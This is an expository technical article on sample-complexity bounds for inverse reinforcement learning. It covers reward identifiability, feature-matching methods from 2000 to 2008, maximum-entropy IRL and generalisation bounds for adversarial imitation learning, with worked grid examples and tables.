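# Sample bounds for inverse reinforcement learning: from state tables to linear features and deep networks

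## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and how to read a sample bound

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming the agent acts optimally or nearly optimally for that reward. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it; IRL works in the opposite direction. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) named two uses for it: acquiring a skill from an expert, and working out what a natural system is optimising. Econometricians study nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice", for instance to recover workers' preferences from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves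 that the standard models of the two fields predict identical behaviour once their random terms are on the same scale.

Demonstrations are expensive, so researchers need to know how many are enough. A sample bound is a formula relating the size of the error to the number of demonstrations. If a method learns about every situation separately, its bound grows with the number of situations and actions. This makes the bound useless for a problem like language, where a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can combine in about 10⁴⁷⁰ ways. In much of the theory since 2000, researchers try to replace that count with something smaller, such as a number of features, a norm, the smoothness of a function or the width of a network.

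### The decision process

A Markov decision process has S states, A actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value is the expected sum of rewards over the H steps, and an optimal policy has the highest value. Some papers replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies each reward once for every step that came before it.

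Suppose a robot moves on a two-by-two grid with a charger in the bottom right cell. It can go up, down, left or right, or stay, so S = 4 and A = 5. It starts in the top left cell, and the horizon H is 3. It earns 1 for each step that it begins at the charger and 0 otherwise. A *tabular* method stores a separate number for each of the 20 pairs of cell and action, and learns nothing about one pair from another.

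Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it goes right and then down, and on tails it goes down and then right. Either way, it spends the third step at the charger. Its state-action occupancy is the probability of each state-action pair at each step. For example, the probability is one half for "top left, right" at step 1, one half for "top right, down" at step 2, and 1 for "charger, stay" at step 3. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding up the results gives the value, which is 1 here. The same calculation works for every policy, and the feature-matching methods of the 2000s are based on it. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, behaviour affects value only through the expected total of each feature.

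### Why more data do not settle the reward

An IRL algorithm receives n trajectories, each a record of states and actions, and has to return a reward that accounts for them. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so that reward is always a solution, whatever the expert does.

Ruling out the zero reward does not help much, because of a transformation called potential shaping. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called the potential. At every step, it adds the next state's potential to the reward and subtracts the current state's, with the potential set to zero once the episode ends. (With discounting, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for the starting state's potential, which is subtracted from the total reward.

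An example with two states, Left and Right, shows the cancellation. The agent starts in Left, takes two steps, and can stay or switch at each one. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in Right. The potential is 2 in Left and 5 in Right.

| Actions | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch, stay | 1, 1 | 2 | 4, −4 | 0 |
| switch, switch | 1, 0 | 1 | 4, −5 | −1 |
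| stay, switch | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| stay, stay | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | −2 |

Each plan's total has fallen by 2, the potential of the starting state, so the best plan and the gaps between plans are unchanged. The individual rewards, however, are very different. For example, staying in Right at the second step had a reward of 1 and now has a reward of −4. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy for any choice of potential. They also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, no other transformation is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the environment.

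An imperfect expert's behaviour reveals somewhat more about the reward than a perfect expert's. A common model has the expert choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of taking that action and then continuing to choose in the same way, and β is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. With β = 1, an expert in Right at the last step stays with probability 73%, since staying gives a reward of 1 and switching gives 0. If staying gave 2, the probability would be 88%. A perfect expert would stay every time in both cases, but the imperfect expert's choice frequencies reveal the scale of the reward, provided that β is known. Shaping, however, lowers the value of both options by 5, which leaves the probability at 73%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward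 Learning*, proved that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity for such experts if the reward depends only on state and action and the data cover every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in terms of fitting. All shaped versions of a reward give the expert's actions the same likelihood, so even a perfect fit does not single one out.

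Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe three responses to this problem. Some researchers add a rule of thumb that selects one reward, such as the one that separates the expert most clearly from other policies. Others collect more kinds of evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing a noisy expert pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The third response is to estimate the feasible reward set, which is all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, instead of a single reward. Shaping does no harm if the goal is only to reproduce the behaviour where it was observed, but it can matter a good deal when the learned reward is used in a new setting.

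### Four targets

Two IRL papers can both state "error at most 0.1" but define error differently. The error may concern any of the following.

- **The reward itself.** The bound limits the distance between the learned and the true reward, and the theorist has to deal with shaping before stating it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that no change of the reward's parameters leaves the expert's behaviour untouched, and then weight errors by how strongly they show up in behaviour.
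- **The set of compatible rewards.** Here the estimate is a set, and the error is the largest distance from a member of either set, true or estimated, to the other set.
- **The value of the imitating policy.** Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, and say openly that they may never recover that reward.
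- **The likelihood of the expert's actions.** The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability that the expert gives to a trajectory and the probability that the learned policy gives to it.

A learner can succeed on one target and fail on another. If it returned the shaped reward in the table, its reward for staying in Right would be off by 5, but its policy would lose no value and its predictions of the expert's actions would be exact. On the grid, an imitator that always goes right and then down earns the same as the coin-tossing robot, but it gives probability zero to half of the robot's trajectories, so its KL divergence is infinite.

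A tiny change to a reward can also remove it from the feasible set. The zero reward is in the set, but a reward of 0.001 for staying in the top left cell, and zero for everything else, is not, because the expert then falls 0.003 short of the best possible return. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, propose reporting this shortfall, which they call reward compatibility, instead of a yes or no. A value of zero means the reward is fully compatible.

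Some conversions work, but the resulting bounds grow with the horizon H. If a learned reward is within ε of the true one for every state and action, its optimal policy loses at most 2Hε in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of D limits the difference in value to H times the square root of D/2. For D = 0.02 and a horizon of 100, this allows a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, which many users would not consider small.

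### Reading the formula

The standard form is "with n samples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ", where the reader chooses the tolerances ε and δ. Suppose an observer estimates the probability that a robot's first move is to the right by the share of n demonstrations that begin that way. By Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result about averages, the error is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that means 738 demonstrations. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises the number to 1,521, and halving ε instead raises it to 2,952. Reducing δ thus requires far fewer extra samples than reducing ε by the same factor, and most IRL bounds follow this pattern. The number of samples that is sufficient or necessary is called the *sample complexity*.

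The probability 1 − δ accounts only for randomness in the sampled demonstrations, not for errors in the model of the expert. A problem is *realisable* if the class of rewards or policies being searched contains the true one, and *misspecified* if it does not. A theorem proved for the realisable case may not hold in the misspecified one.

An upper bound is a number of samples with which a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem of a given kind. With fewer samples than a lower bound, every algorithm fails on at least one of those problems, though it may do well on easier ones. Lazzati and colleagues prove both bounds for the task of judging how compatible a given reward is with the expert in a tabular process whose transition rule the learner has to explore. Both are of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Because the bounds match, a better algorithm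 cannot improve the worst case beyond those factors, and replacing S with something smaller requires further assumptions.

"Of order" hides constants, which can be large. A formula with the right shape may still give a useless number.

### Capacity, and when a bound is vacuous

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one quantity fixed in advance. A learner compares many candidate rewards on the same data, and with enough candidates one of them will fit by accident. Suppose the learner scores each of M candidates by the share of steps at which the expert's action is not optimal under that candidate. To keep all M sample scores near their true averages at once, we divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the candidates. The error bound becomes √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)), which grows with the square root of the logarithm of M. With n = 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.073 for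 a thousand candidates and 0.094 for a million.

If the candidates are instead all reward tables for a grid of a million cells and five actions, with ten possible levels per entry, then M is 10 to the power of five million. The same 1,000 demonstrations then guarantee only that the error is at most 76, for a score that cannot exceed 1. This is a *vacuous bound*, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible outcome. Bringing it below 1 would take nearly six million demonstrations. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but the bound is no evidence that it does.

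The table's S × A entries affect the bound through ln M, which function approximation can reduce by using a parameterised function that generalises across states. If the reward is a weighted sum of k = 20 features and each weight has ten possible levels, M is 10²⁰ and the bound falls from 76 to 0.16, regardless of the grid's size. This assumes that 20 features can express a good enough reward. The bound also covers only the error in the score, so a small value doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct. For example, the zero reward makes every action optimal, so its sample score and true score are both perfect.

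Real weights vary continuously, so M is infinite. The bound can instead use a *covering number*, which is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Its logarithm replaces ln M, and for k weights it grows roughly in proportion to k. This argument works for the log-likelihood of a noisy expert but not for a count of non-optimal steps, because it needs a score that changes little when the reward changes little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that maximum-likelihood guarantees for imitation depend on a similar condition, that the class of policies has a small enough log-covering number.

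*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, one attaches a random +1 or −1 to each of the n data points, finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those signs, and averages the agreement over many draws. A single fixed function scores zero, and a class of ±1-valued functions that can match every pattern scores 1. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on features of length at most 1, the result is at most B/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of features, which is why theorists turn to norms when a network has more weights than there are data points. Covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and norms are all called *capacity*.

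### Demonstrations and comparisons

Large reward models learn from a different kind of evidence, in which people compare two responses and mark the better one. A reward model is a network, usually a pretrained language model that outputs a single number, that developers train to predict these preferences. The usual assumption is that people choose the first response with probability exp(G₁/β)/(exp(G₁/β) + exp(G₂/β)), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two responses. In the two-state table with β = 1, a person would prefer "switch, stay" to "stay, switch" 73% of the time under both the original and the shaped rewards.

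Comparisons also leave some ambiguity, and how much depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between short fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, because a single transition can be compared with an empty fragment. Comparisons between whole trajectories cannot detect potential shaping if the potential is equal in all starting states. These results depend on the exact form of the labeller's noise, because a labeller who never erred would reveal the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the reward is determined only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

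The sample count n also means something different for demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration contains H choices, and interpreting any of them requires some idea of the expert's alternatives and where they would have led. A comparison yields one binary label, whose likelihood depends on the two responses' total rewards and not on the environment. But the compared responses often come from an earlier model, and a later policy may produce quite different ones. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the states or responses that the later policy reaches.

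## Matching expected features, 2000 to 2008

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an observer who knows the expert's whole policy. That policy is optimal if, in every state, the expert's action leads to at least as much expected future value as any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For a fixed policy, future value is a linear function of the rewards, so comparing the expert's action with each alternative gives one linear inequality. The four-cell grid with five actions gives 16 inequalities in 4 unknown rewards. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can search for a solution.

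The zero reward satisfies all 16 inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that gave the widest total margin between the expert's actions and the next-best actions. They capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty on their absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. A very large or continuous state space has too many inequalities to write down. For that case, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell checked only a sample of the states, wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, bounded the weights, and penalised broken inequalities instead of forbidding them, since there may be no combination of the features that makes the expert exactly optimal. Another version estimates values from sampled trajectories. The slides describe the proposed algorithm as an important first step but not a very practical one.

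### Value as a weighted sum

Four years later Abbeel and Ng kept the features but stopped trying to recover the reward. They assumed that the reward of a state is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the values of k known features and w lists their unknown weights. In driving, one feature might equal 1 during a collision and another might equal 1 in the right-hand lane. If we add up the rewards along a trajectory and average over trajectories, the weights factor out:

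value of π = w·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the *feature expectation*, the expected total of each feature when the agent follows policy π. If two policies have close feature expectations, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in their values:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖₂

The symbol ‖·‖₂ denotes the Euclidean length of a vector. If w has length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectation is within 0.1 of the expert's, then the learner's value is also within 0.1 of the expert's. This holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one.

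### The matching loop

Abbeel and Ng then find a policy with the right feature expectation by repeatedly guessing a reward, computing the best policy for it, and checking how close the policies found so far are to the expert. They allow *mixed policies*, which pick one policy at random at the start of each run and stick to it. The feature expectation of a mixed policy is the weighted average of its members' feature expectations.

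In the example of the coin-tossing robot on the two-by-two grid, suppose the two features count the steps begun at the charger and the steps begun in the top right cell. The expert's feature expectation is then (1, 0.5). Abbeel and Ng's *projection method* sets the weights to the difference between the expert's feature expectation and that of the current mixture of policies, then finds an optimal policy for those weights. It adds this policy to the mixture in the proportion that brings the mixture's feature expectation closest to the expert's.

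| Loop | Weights | New policy | Its features | Mixture's features | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | stay in top left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.118 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | right, then down | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.25) | down, then right | (1, 0) | (0.85, 0.45) | 0.158 |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.05) | right, then down | (1, 1) | (0.87, 0.53) | 0.132 |

None of these weight vectors is proportional to the true one, (1, 0). In loop 2 the weights penalise the top right cell, whose true weight is 0. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the policy's value.

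Their *max-margin method* instead chooses the weights that make the expert beat every policy found so far by the largest margin. Finding these weights is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's earlier attempts, and later neural methods train a discriminator to do this. On the grid, the max-margin method finishes after the second loop, because an equal mixture of "right, then down" and "down, then right" matches the expert exactly.

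If the features are scaled so that their totals lie between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods bring the distance down to ε within a number of loops of order k/ε² times a logarithm. In the proof, the distance starts at no more than √k, and each loop multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + ε²)). For 15 features and ε = 0.1, this gives a bound of about 11,000 loops, while their driving experiments, which also had 15 features, ran for 30.

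Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, explain part of the slowness. They show that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Frank–Wolfe adds new policies but never directly removes old ones. After three loops on the grid, "stay in top left" still has a weight of 0.127, so the robot would fail to move in about one run out of eight. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take weight off such policies. The number of loops then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though the stated rate omits the dependence on k and the discount factor.

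### How many demonstrations

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows the expert's feature expectation exactly. In practice the learner estimates it by averaging over n demonstrations, and the sample bound comes from the error in that estimate.

Scale each feature so that its total over a trajectory lies between −1 and 1. For one feature, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average over n independent trajectories is off by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−nτ²/2). The probability that at least one of k averages is off by more than τ is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is the *union bound*. Setting 2k exp(−nτ²/2) equal to δ gives

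n = 2 ln(2k/δ)/τ²

The required τ depends on how large the weights can be. If w has Euclidean length at most 1 and every feature is off by τ, the vector is off by √k × τ, so we need τ = ε/√k and the bound becomes n = 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε². If instead the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, a bound on the *1-norm*, the error in value is a weighted sum of the k feature errors and cannot exceed τ. We can then set τ = ε, which removes the factor k and leaves n = 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε².

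The table gives both counts for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The larger k, 4,096, is the width of the last hidden layer in some language models. The third row uses an assumption explained below.

| Assumption | k = 10 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature total in [−1, 1], weights of Euclidean length at most 1 | 12,000 | 9.8 million |
| Each feature total in [−1, 1], absolute weights adding up to at most 1 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
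| Feature totals and weights both of Euclidean length at most 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

These counts allow all of the error to come from estimation. Abbeel and Ng reserve half of the allowed error for the matching loop, which would multiply the counts by four, but their features lie between 0 and 1, and this narrower range divides the counts by four. Their theorem therefore requires 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² trajectories. The factor 1 − γ appears because they state ε in unscaled units, where totals can reach 1/(1 − γ).

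Abbeel and Ng assumed that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Their bound includes the factor k because their proof switches to Euclidean length. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used the 1-norm throughout and proved a bound that grows only with ln k. Their complete algorithm allows estimation to contribute at most a third of the error, so its guarantee requires nine times the counts in the second row, or about 10,800 and 21,600. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that the logarithmic bound also holds for the projection method.

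### Why the norm matters more than the number of features

The first two rows of the table differ so much at k = 4,096 because they cover rewards of very different sizes. If 4,096 equal weights add up to 1, each is 1/4,096 and the return is at most 1. If they have Euclidean length 1, each is 1/64 and the return can reach 64, so an error of 0.1 is a much smaller fraction of the maximum return. If the allowed error is instead 6.4, which is again one tenth of the maximum, the first formula also gives 2,400 trajectories. Most of the additional trajectories that extra features seem to require are therefore needed to cover larger rewards.

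The number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of features, k, if the vector of feature totals has length at most 1 on every trajectory. Each added feature then reduces how large the others can be. The expected squared distance between the average of n independent such vectors and its expectation is at most 1/n for any k. By a standard concentration inequality, n = (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²/ε² trajectories are enough, or 1,189 for the values above. The bound B/√n on the Rademacher complexity of linear functions is likewise independent of the number of features.

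Requiring the reward weights to have a small norm is a real restriction, however, because the norm, and with it the number of demonstrations needed, can grow with the size of the state space. Suppose that there is one feature for every state-action pair, equal to the share of the episode that the agent spends on it. The shares add up to 1, so the feature vector has length at most 1 whatever S and A are. But the weights are then the entries of the reward table, and if these lie between −1 and 1, the weight vector has a Euclidean length of up to √(SA). For a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, √(SA) is 256, and an error of 0.1 in the average reward per step requires up to 256² × 1,189, or about 78 million, demonstrations. Features that describe the reward using small weights require far fewer, but the mathematics does not guarantee that such features exist for a given task.

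### What the experiments found

Abbeel and Ng's trajectory bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. To test whether this saves demonstrations in practice, they used a grid of 16,384 cells, divided it into 64 square regions with one feature each, and placed rewards in a few regions. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. Their method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, because a reward learned for a region also applies to cells in it that no demonstration visited. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. Their method needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions had rewards.

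The bound is very loose here. For k = 64, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, it requires about 100,000 trajectories. The 1-norm formula from the second row gives about 1,600, which is closer to the experimental result but still pessimistic.

In the driving simulator, one of the authors demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The authors judged that the learned policies reproduced each style, but they had no true reward to score them by. The matching was approximate. The nasty expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%, although their collision rates were similar, at 0.117 and 0.133. With a single trajectory and 15 features, the theorem guarantees only that the scaled error is at most 14, which is uninformative because returns can differ by at most 1. The 1,200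 snapshots in those two minutes contain more information than one independent draw, but they are correlated, and the theorem's bound does not take the extra information into account.

### Playing against the worst reward

A learner that matches the expert's features also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire avoid this by treating the problem as a two-player game. The learner chooses a mixed policy, an opponent chooses the feature weights, and the learner's score is its value minus the expert's under those weights. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer must know in advance that more of each feature is better, other things being equal.

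The apprentice can always score at least zero by copying the expert, and it may do better. Suppose the expert's feature expectation is (0.2, 0.5) and another policy achieves (0.4, 0.6). The other policy is ahead by 0.2 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, so it beats the expert by at least 0.1 whatever weights the opponent chooses. The guarantee becomes that the apprentice's value is at least the expert's value plus the best score achievable in the game, minus ε.

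To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on all features and compute a good policy for those weights. They then multiply each weight by a factor that depends on the gap between the policy and the expert on that feature, which shifts weight towards the features where the policy does worst relative to the expert. They repeat these steps, and the final mixture gives equal probability to every policy found. The number of iterations grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this reduction, too, to the choice of norm.

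Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. A fast expert that was indifferent to collisions had 1.1 collisions per second, as did the projection method. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions per second and 8 departures from the road. The projection method matched those figures exactly, but Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. It drove the same way without any demonstrations.

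That last result indicates that the improvement came from the signs of the features, which already mark collisions as bad, so the algorithm can avoid them without an expert. If the bad driver's true reward was for hitting cars, the apprentice did worse than the expert by that reward, and the theorem did not apply because its assumption about signs was false. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative, which at most roughly doubles k. But if every feature is paired with its negative, the best achievable score is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

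### One distribution among those that match

Many different behaviours can have the same feature expectation. If the only feature on the small grid is time spent at the charger, the robot matches the expert by always going right first, by always going down first, or by any mixture of the two. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier methods offered no principle for choosing among these behaviours. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they picked the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as matching the features requires.

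When each action has only one possible outcome, the solution makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(w·f), where f lists the path's feature totals and the temperature β is 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, so the robot goes each way half the time. A model that chooses one action at a time, according to the value of the best continuation, can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three routes of equal reward, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others.

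The algorithm learns w by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The gradient is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's predicted totals, so the algorithm raises a weight when the expert collects more of that feature than the model predicts. At the maximum the totals match, and the value guarantee of Abbeel and Ng also applies. When each action has a certain outcome, the problem is convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the later causal version, which avoids this assumption by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

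The sampling argument again uses Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the dependence on k is only logarithmic. They also cite a result by Dudík and Schapire, which relates to the earlier discussion of norms. Requiring the model to match each average only to within its sampling error is equivalent to adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to the original problem. Analyses from 2025 and 2026 obtain faster rates for entropy-based linear models of this kind.

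Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and the reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, or about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The gains are modest, but 22 weights were enough to make useful predictions across hundreds of thousands of states.

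The sampling error in value is at most 0.086 with 95% probability, assuming 1,850 independent trips, 22 features scaled to [−1, 1] and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. This bound is informative, unlike the one for the driving simulator, but it is only a rough guide because trips by the same 25 drivers are not independent.

### Missing features and the cost of planning

All these results require someone to supply the features. Suppose the bottom left cell of the small grid is wet and the robot always goes right to avoid it. If the only feature is time at the charger, an imitator that goes through the wet cell on every run still matches the expert's average perfectly. More demonstrations do not help, because they only make the estimate of that average more precise. A designer who compared the routes would notice the difference, since the maximum-entropy model predicts an even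 split between the two routes and the robot never goes down first. But the designer would still have to identify the missing feature.

Abbeel and Ng also cover rewards that are only approximately linear. If the best weighted sum of features is within ζ of the true reward in every state, the unmodelled part can shift the value of each policy by at most Hζ over H steps, so matching the features can lose up to an extra 2Hζ. If ζ is 0.01 and H is 100, this extra loss can reach 2 out of a possible 100, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. With the wet cell, ζ may be large, and matching the features does not reveal its size. Abbeel and Ng named automatic feature construction as an open problem. Twelve years later, *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) still listed the need for informative features among the key challenges of the field.

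Even when the sample bound does not depend on S, the running time can. Each pass through the loop calls a *planning oracle*, a procedure that returns an optimal policy for whatever weights it receives. Enumerating the policies is impractical because there are A to the power of S deterministic ones, which is already 625 for the two-by-two grid. The usual method is value iteration, which *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) says takes S²A operations per sweep in the worst case. For the 128-by-128 grid that is about a billion, although a grid needs fewer in practice because each move leads to only a few cells. Syed and colleagues replaced the whole loop with a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their tests but still has a variable for every state-action pair. The maximum-entropy algorithm also makes repeated passes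 over all the states.

The planner also has to know how actions change the state, and the trajectory bounds above assume that it does. Syed and Schapire sketch an argument for the case where the learner must estimate the transition probabilities from the expert's demonstrations alone. Their argument requires on the order of S³A/ε³ demonstrations, times logarithmic factors. For the 128-by-128 grid and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10¹⁵, even after dividing by the constant 8 in their formula.

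## Neural networks as the reward class in adversarial imitation, 2016 to 2024

Feature matching is limited by the designer's list of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), replaced the list with a neural network. They trained the network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trained the learner until the network could no longer do so. The designer no longer has to choose the features, but the number of demonstrations needed now depends on how rich a class of functions the network can represent.

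### From the worst weights to the worst function

Abbeel and Ng measured imitation by the Euclidean distance between two feature expectations. A search over rewards gives the same number. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, the one that favours the expert most points from the learner's features to the expert's, and the gap in value under it equals the distance between them. Nothing in this search requires the reward to be linear. For any class R of reward functions, we can define

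d(expert, π) = max over r in R of [average r under the expert − average r under π]

where the averages are per step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this the R-distance. Different classes give different distances, some of them familiar.

| Reward class R | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of features, weights of Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between average features |
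| Weighted sums of features, absolute weights adding up to at most 1 | Largest gap in any single feature |
| All functions between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences in occupancy |
| Functions that change no faster than their input (1-Lipschitz) | Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one occupancy into the other |
| Neural networks of a given shape | "Neural network distance" |

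On the grid whose bottom left cell is wet, the expert goes right and then down, while the imitator goes down and then right. The distance between them is zero if R contains only multiples of the charger feature. Adding the function that is −1 in the bottom left cell and 0 elsewhere raises the distance to at least 1/3, because the imitator spends one step in three in that cell.

Ho and Ermon's version uses a classifier called the discriminator. For each state-action pair, it outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. In the form given by Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, training adjusts the discriminator to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

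average of ln D under π + average of ln(1 − D) under the expert

If the discriminator D can be any function, the best D for a fixed policy π is ρ(π)/(ρ(π) + ρ(expert)), where ρ is the occupancy of the state-action pair. Substituting this D into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two occupancies from their midpoint. It is zero only when the occupancies are equal.

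Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, describe the general method of subtracting a convex penalty on the reward inside the maximum. Each penalty produces its own measure of mismatch. A penalty that is zero inside R and infinite outside gives the R-distance, and Ho and Ermon's penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Zhou, Li and colleagues also add a bonus for entropy in the policy.

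In practice, each iteration runs the policy for some episodes, takes a gradient step on the discriminator using the new data and the demonstrations, and then takes a step on the policy to increase its reward, −ln D. This avoids solving a complete planning problem, which required heavy computation in the earlier methods. The convergence of these alternating steps is a separate problem.

An unrestricted discriminator fails on finite data. Suppose states are continuous and the learner already copies the expert perfectly. A thousand state-action pairs from the expert and a thousand from the learner will have none in common, so some function equals 0 on the first set and 1 on the second. The sampled divergence is therefore at its maximum, ln 2, however large the sample, although the true divergence is zero. Xu, Li and Yu avoid this by analysing the distance for a restricted class of discriminators,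 which is also closer to what a real network computes.

### The terms of the bound

Let m be the number of state-action pairs sampled from the expert, with another m from the learner, and let every function in R lie between −Δ and Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, Xu, Li and Yu prove that

true distance ≤ best sampled distance + training gap + 2 Rad(expert) + 2 Rad(learner) + 12Δ√(ln(2/δ)/m)

The best sampled distance is the smallest that any policy in the learner's class achieves on the samples. It is not exactly zero even if the class contains the expert, since two samples from the same policy differ a little. The training gap is the amount by which the trained policy's sampled distance exceeds this minimum. The theorem takes the gap as given, so it does not limit how large the gap can be if the optimiser gets stuck. Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the reward class on each sample,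 and the last term is the confidence term.

For linear rewards with features and weights of length at most 1, each Rad is at most 1/√m. With δ = 0.05, the complexity terms add up to 4/√m and the confidence term is 23/√m, so reducing their sum to 0.1 requires about 73,000 pairs. Most of that number comes from the constant 12 in the confidence term, and the capacity of this simple class has much less effect.

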